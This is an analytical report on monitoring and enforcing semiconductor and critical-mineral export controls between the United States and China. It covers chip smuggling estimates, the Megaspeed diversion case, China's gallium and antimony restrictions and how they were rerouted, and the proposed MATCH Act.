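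Trade records could establish how many chips Megaspeed imported, but it took an inventory to find out how many it still had. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 unaccounted for would be worth about $1.7 billion at Megaspeed's average price. Some may have been waiting for installation. A letter from Senator Cotton's office mentions that American officials found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

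The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to the Department of Justice (2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS added the company to the Entity List in November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS can find such a risk without proof that any chip reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

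### Estimating the total

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimated number of chips is lower, about 466,000, because some are more powerful than an H100; a newer B200 counts as about two and a half. The smuggled chips would provide roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

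The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts outside China, with 12 alleged cases from indictments and press reports that involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two unproven cases, Megaspeed's missing chips and a prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reports that the Supermicro co-founder charged in the second case has pleaded not guilty, and the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China.

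Epoch AI allows for this by counting between half and all of the Supermicro chips, and between none and all of Megaspeed's. It takes off roughly another 20 per cent for inaccurate reports. Then it divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light, about 25 per cent. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with random values, but the midpoints give a similar answer:

- Supermicro case: 141,000 × 75% = 106,000 H100-equivalents
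- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 50% = 56,000
- the other ten cases: about 30,000
- total after the discount for inaccurate reports: 192,000 × 80% = 154,000
- including undetected smuggling: 154,000 ÷ 25% = 616,000

Epoch AI's own median for this approach is about 530,000. The final step quadruples the total, and it is the step with the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI based its 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. With a rate of 10 per cent, the same calculation gives 1.5 million, and with 80 per cent it gives 190,000. (The text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for this rate, but a note gives 10 to 60.)

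The second approach starts from sellers inside China, where reselling restricted chips is legal and openly advertised. Newspaper reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, then divides by 82 per cent, its estimate of the share of smuggled chips that pass through such sellers. For example, 75 sellers handling 2,000 chips each would give 150,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 183,000 chips a year. The uncertainty is even greater here, because Epoch AI thinks a typical seller could handle anywhere from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

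The closeness of the two medians is only mildly reassuring, because ranges this wide were likely to overlap somewhat. The two approaches also share evidence. Five cases appear in both, and some of the servers that reporters saw for sale in China may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Averaging the two approaches narrows the final range, which is justified only if their errors are mostly independent.

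Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates aren't independent, since ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting sales inside China.

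### Why so few chips appear in public documents

| Evidence | Chips |
|---|---|
| C4ADS, university and institute purchases | 56 |
| C4ADS, 50 shipments | about 440, at the same average price |
| Epoch AI, alleged cases | about 157,000 |
| Epoch AI, estimated total through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) |

The chips that C4ADS found in purchases and shipments come to about 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's total. C4ADS thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the problem, with good reason. It counted only chips that a document named. Its procurement search covered only universities and research institutes, over about six months. China's large technology companies need far more chips but generally don't publish their purchases. Many countries also keep customs declarations private.

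Vague descriptions hide more chips, because a search for "H100" won't find a declaration that reads "server". Costello found that procurement records often present servers as Chinese even though they contain American accelerators. The Wire China notes that official procurement data also conceal some buyers' names, which usually indicates a sensitive state organisation.

Another reason is that a few very large operations seem to account for most of the trade. The two biggest cases on Epoch AI's list involve about 130,000 chips, and the other ten involve about 27,000 in total. Searching public documents for named chips can find dozens of small sales and still miss one operation that moved a hundred times as many chips. Investigators learned about the largest cases from company records, inspections and informants in the trade, as well as from shipping data.

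The gap may be smaller than it appears, because the increase from 157,000 alleged chips to 466,000 depends on Epoch AI's assumption about undetected smuggling. If investigators have already found most of the large operations, the true total is much lower than 466,000. C4ADS's count of 500 chips doesn't narrow the range, because it comes from incomplete records and is compatible with almost any total.

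### Named buyers and total production

Shipment records can connect a particular chip to its buyer, which component data can't do. Export figures show Korean memory going to Taiwan in the same way whether the finished accelerator ends up in Texas or Shenzhen. BIS needs a company's name to put it on the Entity List, and prosecutors need specific transactions to bring charges. The Department of Justice counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

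Component data would probably not reveal smuggling even on the scale that Epoch AI estimates. Epoch thinks 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, about 6 per cent of the 4.5 million AI chips it thinks Nvidia sold that year. The price of HBM is too uncertain for an estimate based on memory exports to show a difference that small.

Smuggling on that scale would still matter to China. The 660,000 H100-equivalents equal three-quarters of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. An estimate of China's access to AI chips based only on its memory supply and chipmaking tools would therefore omit a large source.

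Component data are much better for measuring total production, however, because HBM has so few suppliers and export figures appear quickly. Researchers who track shipments depend on whatever documents are public, often long after the chips have arrived. C4ADS published its list of 2023–2025 shipments in September 2026, at least eight months after any buyer would have received the chips.

### Computing rented abroad

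A Chinese company can also use restricted chips by renting time on servers in another country. No chip enters China, so there is no shipment to find, and Epoch AI's estimate excludes this computing. Such renting was generally legal before the US rule of November 2026 on remote access.

Little public information exists on how much Chinese companies use AI chips in data centres abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking a newspaper story that Chinese engineers had used Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres to build AI models. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies hurried to secure more Nvidia capacity in November 2026 for fear of new American limits on remote use.

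Procurement notices show that some public institutions in China rent computing. Northwestern Polytechnical University signed five such contracts in 2026, including two in January for servers with eight H200s each. Nvidia had no licence to sell H200s to China until February, so if those servers were in China, the chips had almost certainly arrived without a licence. The notices give little information about where the chips came from.

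Finished AI models can also provide evidence of which chips their developers used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of Chinese models. Trained weights retain traces of their starting values, which depend on the hardware that generated them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026 match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper generation. This is strong evidence that the developers had access to Blackwells, and they likely trained the models on them. It doesn't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

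## China's restrictions on chip materials

China also restricts exports of chip materials. It has required licences to export gallium and germanium since August 2023, and it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025. Customs offices recorded the trade before and after each change, so these controls are close to an experiment in cutting off an input.

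Little of this metal ends up in AI accelerators. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in radar and power electronics, including those in data centres. Germanium goes into fibre-optic cable, and antimony into lead batteries, solar glass and flame retardants in cables and circuit boards. The trade is worth studying mainly as a test of how well controls on materials work and how well outsiders can track them.

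### The Chinese rules

Wachtmeister (2025), in *China's mineral export restrictions*, sets the Chinese measures beside American ones. Most came within days of each other.

| Date | Chinese measure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch and Japanese plans to restrict tools, in March |
| October 2023 | Licences for graphite | Tighter US chip controls, three days earlier |
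| August 2024 | Licences for antimony | No obvious trigger |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | US controls on HBM and tools, one day earlier |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals | A 10% US tariff, the same day |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | A further 34% US tariff, two days earlier |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign-made goods | The US rule on affiliates, in September |

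The licences also work as a tracking system. Antimony exporters must submit the contract, a description of the importer, and proof of who will use the metal and for what, according to the trade law firm ST&R. China's Ministry of Commerce therefore learns which foreign companies depend on Chinese supply. Outside analysts have to infer this from customs totals.

The December 2024 ban covered resale by "any organization or individual of any country or region", as CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* explains. A Japanese company that resold Chinese gallium to an American customer would break the ban. The October 2025 rules, modelled on the US foreign direct product rule, went further by requiring licences for foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of controlled Chinese material. China suspended these rules within weeks as part of a trade truce, so no trade data show whether China could have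 enforced them.

The truce also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In November 2026 China extended both suspensions by two months. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the extension for rare earths, and People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives 27 January 2027 as the new end date for the other metals. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) link the timing to that of the truce. A separate ban on exporting dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

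China added more restrictions in 2026. In June it put ten American organisations on its export control list, its counterpart to the US Entity List. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports* that nobody, in China or elsewhere, may pass Chinese dual-use goods on to them. In October the ministry announced that exporters would have to register 40 more products from the AI, biotechnology and solar industries before shipping them (Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*). Registration does not necessarily stop a sale, but it gives officials a record of it in advance.

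### Beijing's reasons and other readings

The Ministry of Commerce says the controls "safeguard national security and interests", and for antimony it also cited non-proliferation. It has said the policy targets no country and that it will approve exports that meet the requirements. The military reason is plausible, since gallium is used in radar and antimony hardens ammunition. The US government defends its chip controls in similar terms. But Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the Global Times that the November extension showed "goodwill and flexibility". This suggests the controls are not purely protective, since a government would be unlikely to relax a purely protective measure as a gesture of goodwill.

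Wachtmeister thinks China introduced the first controls mainly to deter further American restrictions on technology. He cites the timing and the fact that Chinese customs recorded no gallium exports to the United States or the Netherlands once licensing began, 16 months before the formal ban.

Another possible explanation for the Dutch case is that Rotterdam is a trading hub for metals, and a trader who buys for stock can't name a final user. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) notes that, for this reason, the licensing rules made it difficult to rebuild stocks outside China. Japan also restricted chipmaking tools in 2023 but kept receiving Chinese gallium.

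China may also want to keep more manufacturing at home. After the controls began, average exports of unwrought (raw) gallium fell by 66 per cent, but exports of wrought (further processed) gallium fell by only 4 per cent. Rare earths followed a similar pattern. Magnet exports recovered within months of the April 2025 controls, but Silverado Policy Accelerator's *USMCA Critical Minerals Data Dashboard* (2025) reports that China was still heavily restricting exports of the controlled metals and compounds in July 2026.

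### Gallium

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in the year of the ban, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), an annual summary by the US Geological Survey.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of gallium metal, tonnes | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25 |
| Reported consumption, tonnes | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19 |
| Consumers' stocks at year end, tonnes | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
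| Average import price per kilogram | $365 | $439 | $580 |
| Imports of gallium arsenide wafers, tonnes | 163 | 152 | 110 |

*Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that the controls raised prices but gave China no lasting leverage, because American companies switched to Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers and used as much gallium as before. The consumption figures support this, but they leave out gallium that arrives inside other products. CSIS estimates that counting the gallium in wafers, magnets and LEDs could raise the total to 200 tonnes a year.

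The new suppliers are also not fully independent of China. Hart and Funaiole point out in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that these suppliers mostly recover gallium from manufacturing scrap, and that this gallium originally came from China.

The import figures are also puzzling, because imports rose by 14 tonnes in 2025 while consumption and consumers' stocks barely changed. Traders may have stockpiled the difference. Some metal may also have crossed the border more than once, because Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, has plants in Canada and the United States.

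Little of the increase can be gallium that left China openly, because Chinese exports of unwrought gallium to all countries fell by 94 per cent in 2025. In BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation, the American dealer Levi Parker describes getting about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China. Shippers relabelled the packages as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent them through another Asian country. At that rate, Parker's company would import about 2.4 tonnes a year, equal to about a tenth of recorded American imports in 2025.

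American law allows companies to buy Chinese gallium, so Parker did not need to disguise it from American customs officers. Mirror data can therefore reveal smuggled gallium, but they are little help in finding smuggled accelerators.

Suspending the ban did not restore the trade. The price of gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, according to Hart and Funaiole, while prices inside China held steady. If Chinese companies could export freely, they would sell abroad until the two prices moved closer together. China suspended only the ban and kept its licensing system, although the White House had described the truce as the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023.

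Hart and Funaiole offer four possible reasons for the delay: a backlog of applications, concern about military use, an attempt to help Chinese manufacturers, and a wish to keep bargaining power. A backlog doesn't fit well with the experience of AXT, a maker of gallium arsenide wafers. The company said it generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but had received none for customers in the United States, whom the authorities treat as dual-use buyers.

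### Antimony through Thailand and Mexico

The evidence of rerouting is better for antimony. The table shows China's exports of antimony oxide to all countries. The 2024 figures are calculated from the annual changes in SunSirs' *China's Major Antimony Products Trade Sees Dual Decline in Imports and Exports* (2026), which also gives the figure for December 2025. The others come from SMM's *China's antimony trioxide exports fell by around 83.3% MoM in May* (2025), *Antimony oxide exports fell sharply by 45% in June* (2025) and *China's Antimony Ingot Production in February 2026 Sees Sharp Month-on-Month Decline* (2026).

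| Month | Exports, tonnes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2024 | about 2,530 | Licensing began in September |
| December 2024 | about 980 | Ban on sales to the US |
| April 2025 | 957 | |
| May 2025 | 159 | Crackdown on smuggling |
| June 2025 | 87 | |
| December 2025 | 382 | First full month after the suspension |
| April 2026 | 379 | |
| May 2026 | 193 | |

None of the oxide went directly to the United States after licensing began. Reuters inferred that Chinese antimony was arriving by other routes from several records:

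- Thailand and Mexico rose into the top three markets for Chinese antimony in early 2025. Neither had been in the top ten in 2023.
- The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from the two countries between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined.
- Neither country mines much antimony, and each has only one smelter.
- Bills of lading show that Thai Unipet, a subsidiary of a Chinese producer, shipped at least 3,366 tonnes to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company that had previously bought most of its antimony oxide from Unipet's parent.

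This is strong circumstantial evidence, but the bills of lading don't show where the raw material came from. Unipet could have used antimony from other countries or from older stocks. Mexico's smelter is another possible explanation. Its owner, US Antimony, told Argus Media that it processes ore from countries including Chad, Bolivia and Australia. But the smelter restarted only in April 2025, and the whole company produced about 100 tonnes a month that year, so it can't explain the surge over the winter. Higher demand could also have increased imports. A distributor quoted in Fastmarkets' *Antimony 2026* calls data-centre cable "a big driver".

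Chinese antimony exports to Thailand fell by 90 per cent from their April record after the crackdown on smuggling began in May 2025, and those to Mexico stopped, according to Malaya's *Chinese exports of 2 critical minerals plunge even as rare earths rebound* (2025). This makes it more likely that earlier shipments were being rerouted, because a campaign against smuggling would be less likely to reduce sales to ordinary customers so sharply. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *U.S. Imports of Germanium* (2025) found that American germanium imports also fell. From May to July they were 76 per cent lower than a year earlier, when China required licences but had not yet banned sales.

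Rerouting can explain only part of America's antimony supply, though. *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026) puts American oxide imports at 24,000 tonnes in 2024 and an estimated 39,000 in 2025. China's total recorded exports in 2025 were 5,898 tonnes, or 15 per cent of that estimate. S&P Global's *Antimony Market Report* (2026) puts the capacity of smelters outside China and Russia, excluding Chinese-owned ones, at about 33,000 tonnes a year. Unless the import estimate is too high, some of the oxide must have come from old stocks, Chinese-owned or Russian smelters, or undeclared Chinese exports.

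Estimates of rerouting also vary widely for goods in general. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) cites figures from $40 billion to $303 billion a year, depending on the method and definition.

Antimony prices moved very differently from gallium prices. They rose from $9.80 a pound in August 2024 to $27.50 in June 2025, then fell to $20.30 by November. S&P Global puts the 2026 price at about $27 per kilogram, or roughly $12 a pound, not far above the price before the controls. Chinese oxide exports in the spring of 2026 were still no more than 15 per cent of their 2024 average, so a recovery in those exports doesn't explain the fall. Other suppliers and less stockpiling are likelier causes.

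### Materials compared with tools

A single machine is much easier to track than a kilogram of metal. ASML sells only a few hundred lithography machines a year. Refined gallium is nearly uniform, and the 19 tonnes that American companies report using in a year would fill about three cubic metres. But total trade in a metal can be easier to measure than total trade in restricted tools. Antimony oxide has its own six-digit customs code, while the codes for tools combine restricted and unrestricted models.

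A toolmaker can also withhold maintenance and spare parts after a sale, and ST&R notes that the American rules of December 2024 cover software keys that customers need to use some equipment. China can't disable gallium it has already sold, so it can only refuse a licence for the buyer's next shipment.

Materials are easy to stockpile, but they get used up, whereas a stockpiled lithography machine can run for many years. American consumers' 3.4 tonnes of gallium would last about two months at the reported rate of use.

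For the same reason, a ban on materials can cause shortages much sooner. China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell by 73 per cent in May 2025, the month after it began requiring licences, and some carmakers in Europe and the United States had to pause production. The United States and China agreed in June to speed up licences. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that magnet exports to the United States fell by 20 per cent between July and August 2026, to 512 tonnes, just before a meeting between the two countries' presidents. One month's fall is weak evidence of a deliberate restriction, because orders also vary.

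New sources of materials generally take years to develop, while advanced tools may take China more than a decade, according to ASML's chief executive. Hart and Funaiole expect new gallium projects to reach full operation in mid-2027 at the earliest, four years after China announced its first controls. For antimony, S&P Global calculates that the smelters planned outside China would still leave a gap of about 27 per cent between capacity and demand in 2030.

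Chinese gallium may be harder to replace than the metal's abundance suggests. In January 2025, China restricted the technology for extracting gallium with special resins, and CSIS reports that one Chinese company, Sunresin, makes up to 90 per cent of the world's supply of these resins. Other methods work but cost more. According to Schnebele, plants outside China, Japan and Russia still have about 100 tonnes of unused annual capacity, five times what American companies report using. But their owners would have to restart them knowing that China could lift its restrictions and bring the price down again.

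## How monitoring enters export-control decisions

Governments can use trade evidence to choose which items to restrict, spot backfilling and diversion, judge whether an earlier rule worked, and persuade allies. Because officials also rely on unpublished intelligence and company secrets, outsiders can rarely prove that a particular figure led to a particular rule, though the controls on Russia are the clearest exception.

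### The list for Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, investigators took apart Russian missiles and drones recovered from the battlefield and recorded the foreign parts inside. Officials from the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom matched those parts to six-digit HS codes and published the codes as the Common High Priority List. The list grew to 50 codes in four tiers. The top tier has four codes, all for integrated circuits: processors and controllers, memories, amplifiers, and a category for all other integrated circuits. The lower tiers cover other electronics, mechanical parts such as bearings, and machines for making and testing components.

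The list gave customs officers a simple way to use battlefield evidence. An officer in a third country could question a shipment of processors bound for Russia without identifying the model. BIS told exporters to look closely at new customers for these goods, especially trading companies founded after the invasion. Analysts could look for countries whose imports of the listed goods and exports to Russia had risen together. Because the governments used the same codes, they could also compare their figures.

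This method works only partly for AI chips. The first code on the Russian list, 8542.31, covers packaged H200s as well as ordinary processors and controllers. That breadth matters little for Russia, because the coalition restricts almost every chip under the code and nearly any shipment is suspect. But mainland China legally imports large quantities of ordinary processors and controllers, so an officer who stopped everything under 8542.31 would block much legal trade and find very few accelerators.

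Investigators also lack the physical evidence they had in Ukraine, because accelerators stay inside data centres. The nearest equivalent came in October 2024, when TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei accelerator. US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had records of whose design the die was, so one chip was enough to trace it to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any dealings with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a rule requiring foundries to check their customers more carefully. The timing makes a connection to the TechInsights discovery very likely.

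### Choosing what to restrict

When BIS introduced its control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, it emphasised the memory's role in AI models and supercomputers. Very few companies make HBM, so market shares probably influenced the decision too, but this is an inference.

The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools, would make evidence about supply part of the legal test for export controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version that Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in April 2026, would control a tool or component if no "country of concern" produces it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add others. Officials would have 60 days to list everything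 that meets the test and would update the list every year.

To apply this test, officials would need to know what Chinese toolmakers can build and how many machines they sell. They can't learn this from customs statistics, because a Chinese machine sold to a Chinese factory crosses no border. The test also refers to Chinese production on the date the bill becomes law. If a Chinese company learned to make a tool two years later, that alone would not take the tool off the list, although the whole act would expire after five years.

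### Diversion and the November 2026 rule

The best-documented case of apparent diversion leading to a restriction is BIS's listing of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported far more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. On 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers to China, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The public record doesn't show whether the gap between imports and inventory prompted the investigation or whether officials found the gap after a tip.

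The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order.) The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries "unacceptable", and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

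Public shipment records explain only part of this list. C4ADS, the non-profit that traced smuggled chips, found routes through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but only Malaysia is among the five. Megaspeed's case could explain why Singapore is on the list. BIS may have had intelligence about the others, or may have wanted to act before smugglers moved there.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need a licence in the five countries, but Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter has to report the transaction. For a data centre in Malaysia, BIS receives a report of the chips going into it if an American cloud company is building it, and a licence application if the company is Malaysian. Together, the reports and applications would give BIS a record of legal shipments, which no customs code provides, to compare with what inspectors later find.

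The rule also covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. Those already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people.

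Shipping data are almost useless for enforcing this part of the rule, because whether a licence is needed depends on who logs in. Data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions or tighter controls.

### Checks at the foundry and packaging plant

The November rule also affects the stages before an accelerator is finished. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under ECCN 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful AI chips, unless they can show otherwise. BIS accepts the word of chip designers it treats as approved or authorised. For other designers' chips, an approved packaging company could overcome the presumption by confirming, for example, that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors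 (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion).

BIS now gives designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in places to which AI chip exports need a licence. BIS says this gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. For example, a Chinese company might place an order through a design firm it controls in Singapore. A customs officer would be unlikely to notice, but the foundry has the design and knows who is paying.

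Market concentration makes this kind of upstream monitoring possible, since only a few companies can make or package these chips. But a foundry earns money from the customers it has to investigate. TSMC already had strong reasons to avoid supplying Huawei in 2024 and still made dies that ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

### Judging whether a rule worked

A product's specifications can provide the quickest evidence that a control has failed. In October 2023, for example, BIS rewrote its chip limits to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800. Customs statistics could not have helped much with this decision, because they don't separate accelerator cards from gaming cards.

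For chipmaking tools, sales records by model were more useful than statistical studies of total trade. After the Dutch control on immersion lithography machines, Chinese buyers moved from the restricted models to the next best one, the NXT:1980i. ASML's records showed this shift, but someone who saw only total Dutch exports could have concluded that the control had no effect.

The April version of the MATCH Act would close that gap by covering all immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". (Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up each layer of a chip with the one below.) The bill cites no sales figures. But one of its co-sponsors, John Moolenaar, chairs the House committee that obtained ASML's records, so the records probably had some influence.

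Some decisions don't involve this kind of test. BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule without ever enforcing it, so there were no results to judge.

### Persuading allies: the MATCH Act

The committee's sales records also support the case for allied controls, because they include Dutch and Japanese sales that American rules did not stop. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the MATCH Act, argues that gaps in allied rules let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older lithography machines and use them to make advanced chips. These sales were not backfilling in the strict sense, because ASML had no American competitor to replace.

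The April bill would require the following controls on China. In each case officials would have a policy of refusing licences.

| What it covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Tools and parts that China can't make at a comparable level | All of China, except existing foreign-owned factories |
| Any other item within reach of US export rules, including ordinary parts | "Covered facilities" |
| Maintenance | Listed tools anywhere in China, with the same exception, and all items at covered facilities |

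Covered facilities include factories making advanced chips and all Chinese toolmakers. They also include every plant run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC or YMTC, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Partners in joint research can count too.

Besides immersion lithography machines, the bill names tools for etching and filling through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in stacked memory. Their inclusion would make it harder for CXMT to expand HBM production. The bill also treats equipment in three broad ECCNs as meeting the supply test unless officials decide otherwise.

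The provision on parts would change the most for Japanese suppliers. A Japanese company can currently sell a standard vacuum pump to a listed Chinese toolmaker without anyone's permission. Under the bill, the United States could claim authority over the pump if it contained any controlled American content, or a chip presumably made with American technology. Nearly any pump with an electronic controller contains such a chip.

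Maintenance includes repairs, remote help, software updates, training and advice. FDD Action thinks ending it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. That is plausible for lithography machines, which need constant attention, but nobody has tested how long Chinese engineers could keep them running with their own parts.

### The deadline for allies

US officials would begin talks with allied governments as soon as the bill became law. They would have 150 days to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls. If some had not, the United States would have to apply its own rules to tools from those countries. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". They could later lift the US rules for a country that complied. If they decided that the country had stopped complying, they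 would have to restore the rules within 60 days.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains how Washington could enforce chip controls on ASML and Tokyo Electron. Both companies depend on American technology, so the United States could threaten to cut off their access to it, fine them or even seize assets.

The grace period could give Chinese buyers time to stockpile immersion machines. McGuire puts Chinese purchases in 2024 at 90 machines. At that rate, Chinese factories would receive about 37 more in 150 days and 59 in 240. Buyers would have good reason to ask for faster delivery, though ASML might not be able to provide it. The bill would require officials who wanted the extension to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

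### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to who would make the decision. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry says each country should set its own export rules and calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as saying the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Better trade data can't answer this objection, because a Dutch minister could accept every figure in the House committee's report and still refuse.

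Two other objections depend more on evidence. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said existing rules made the bill unnecessary. But China bought 70 per cent of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, when those rules were in force. The rules are adequate for denying China the best machines, but not for limiting how many 7-nanometre chips it can make with older ones.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese competitors to develop their own tools faster. Dutch MPs have similarly warned that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The evidence on this is mixed, and analysts at CSIS disagree about it.

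Sjoerdsma also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that €5 billion to €7 billion of sales were at risk, between 15 and 21 per cent of ASML's 2025 total. It added that ASML could probably sell most of those machines elsewhere because demand is strong. If that is right, the financial damage would be much smaller than the value of the lost Chinese orders, at least during the current boom.

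### Where the bill stood on 9 December 2026

As of 9 December, the MATCH Act was part of the annual defence bill, which the House had not yet voted on. Congressional leaders had been considering including the Act since at least July, when a package of amendments to the bill contained it and two bills on AI chips, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave his approval on 3 December.

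News reports then seemed to conflict. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) relayed Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to the following year. That evening, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's Reuters article *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the bill included the MATCH Act and that the House could vote that week. A delay into 2027 was still possible because the Senate also had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

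McGuire told Reuters that the version in the defence bill was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that suppliers can currently export to China. The April text shows what the sponsors wanted, but the final law may be narrower than that text.

Shepardson and Freifeld attribute the bill's momentum in the autumn to revelations about an affair between Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. The House committee had published its sales records more than a year earlier. That trade evidence helped to define the problem, but the scandal seems to have done more to bring the bill close to a vote.

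### A register of key components

Several proposals would give officials better data than they have now. The House committee has suggested a confidential list of American-only parts. The MATCH Act's yearly review would be broader, covering tools and components from all allied countries and the Chinese factories that might use them.

Such a register would be fairly cheap, because a few large toolmakers buy most of the important parts and already know their suppliers. It would also let BIS avoid controls that only move a sale from an American company to a Japanese one. The main difficulty is keeping the register secret, because Chinese toolmakers could use a list of parts that China can't replace to decide what to stockpile and develop first. The yearly list under the MATCH Act would go to congressional committees, so more people would have access.

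### Counting memory and logic dies

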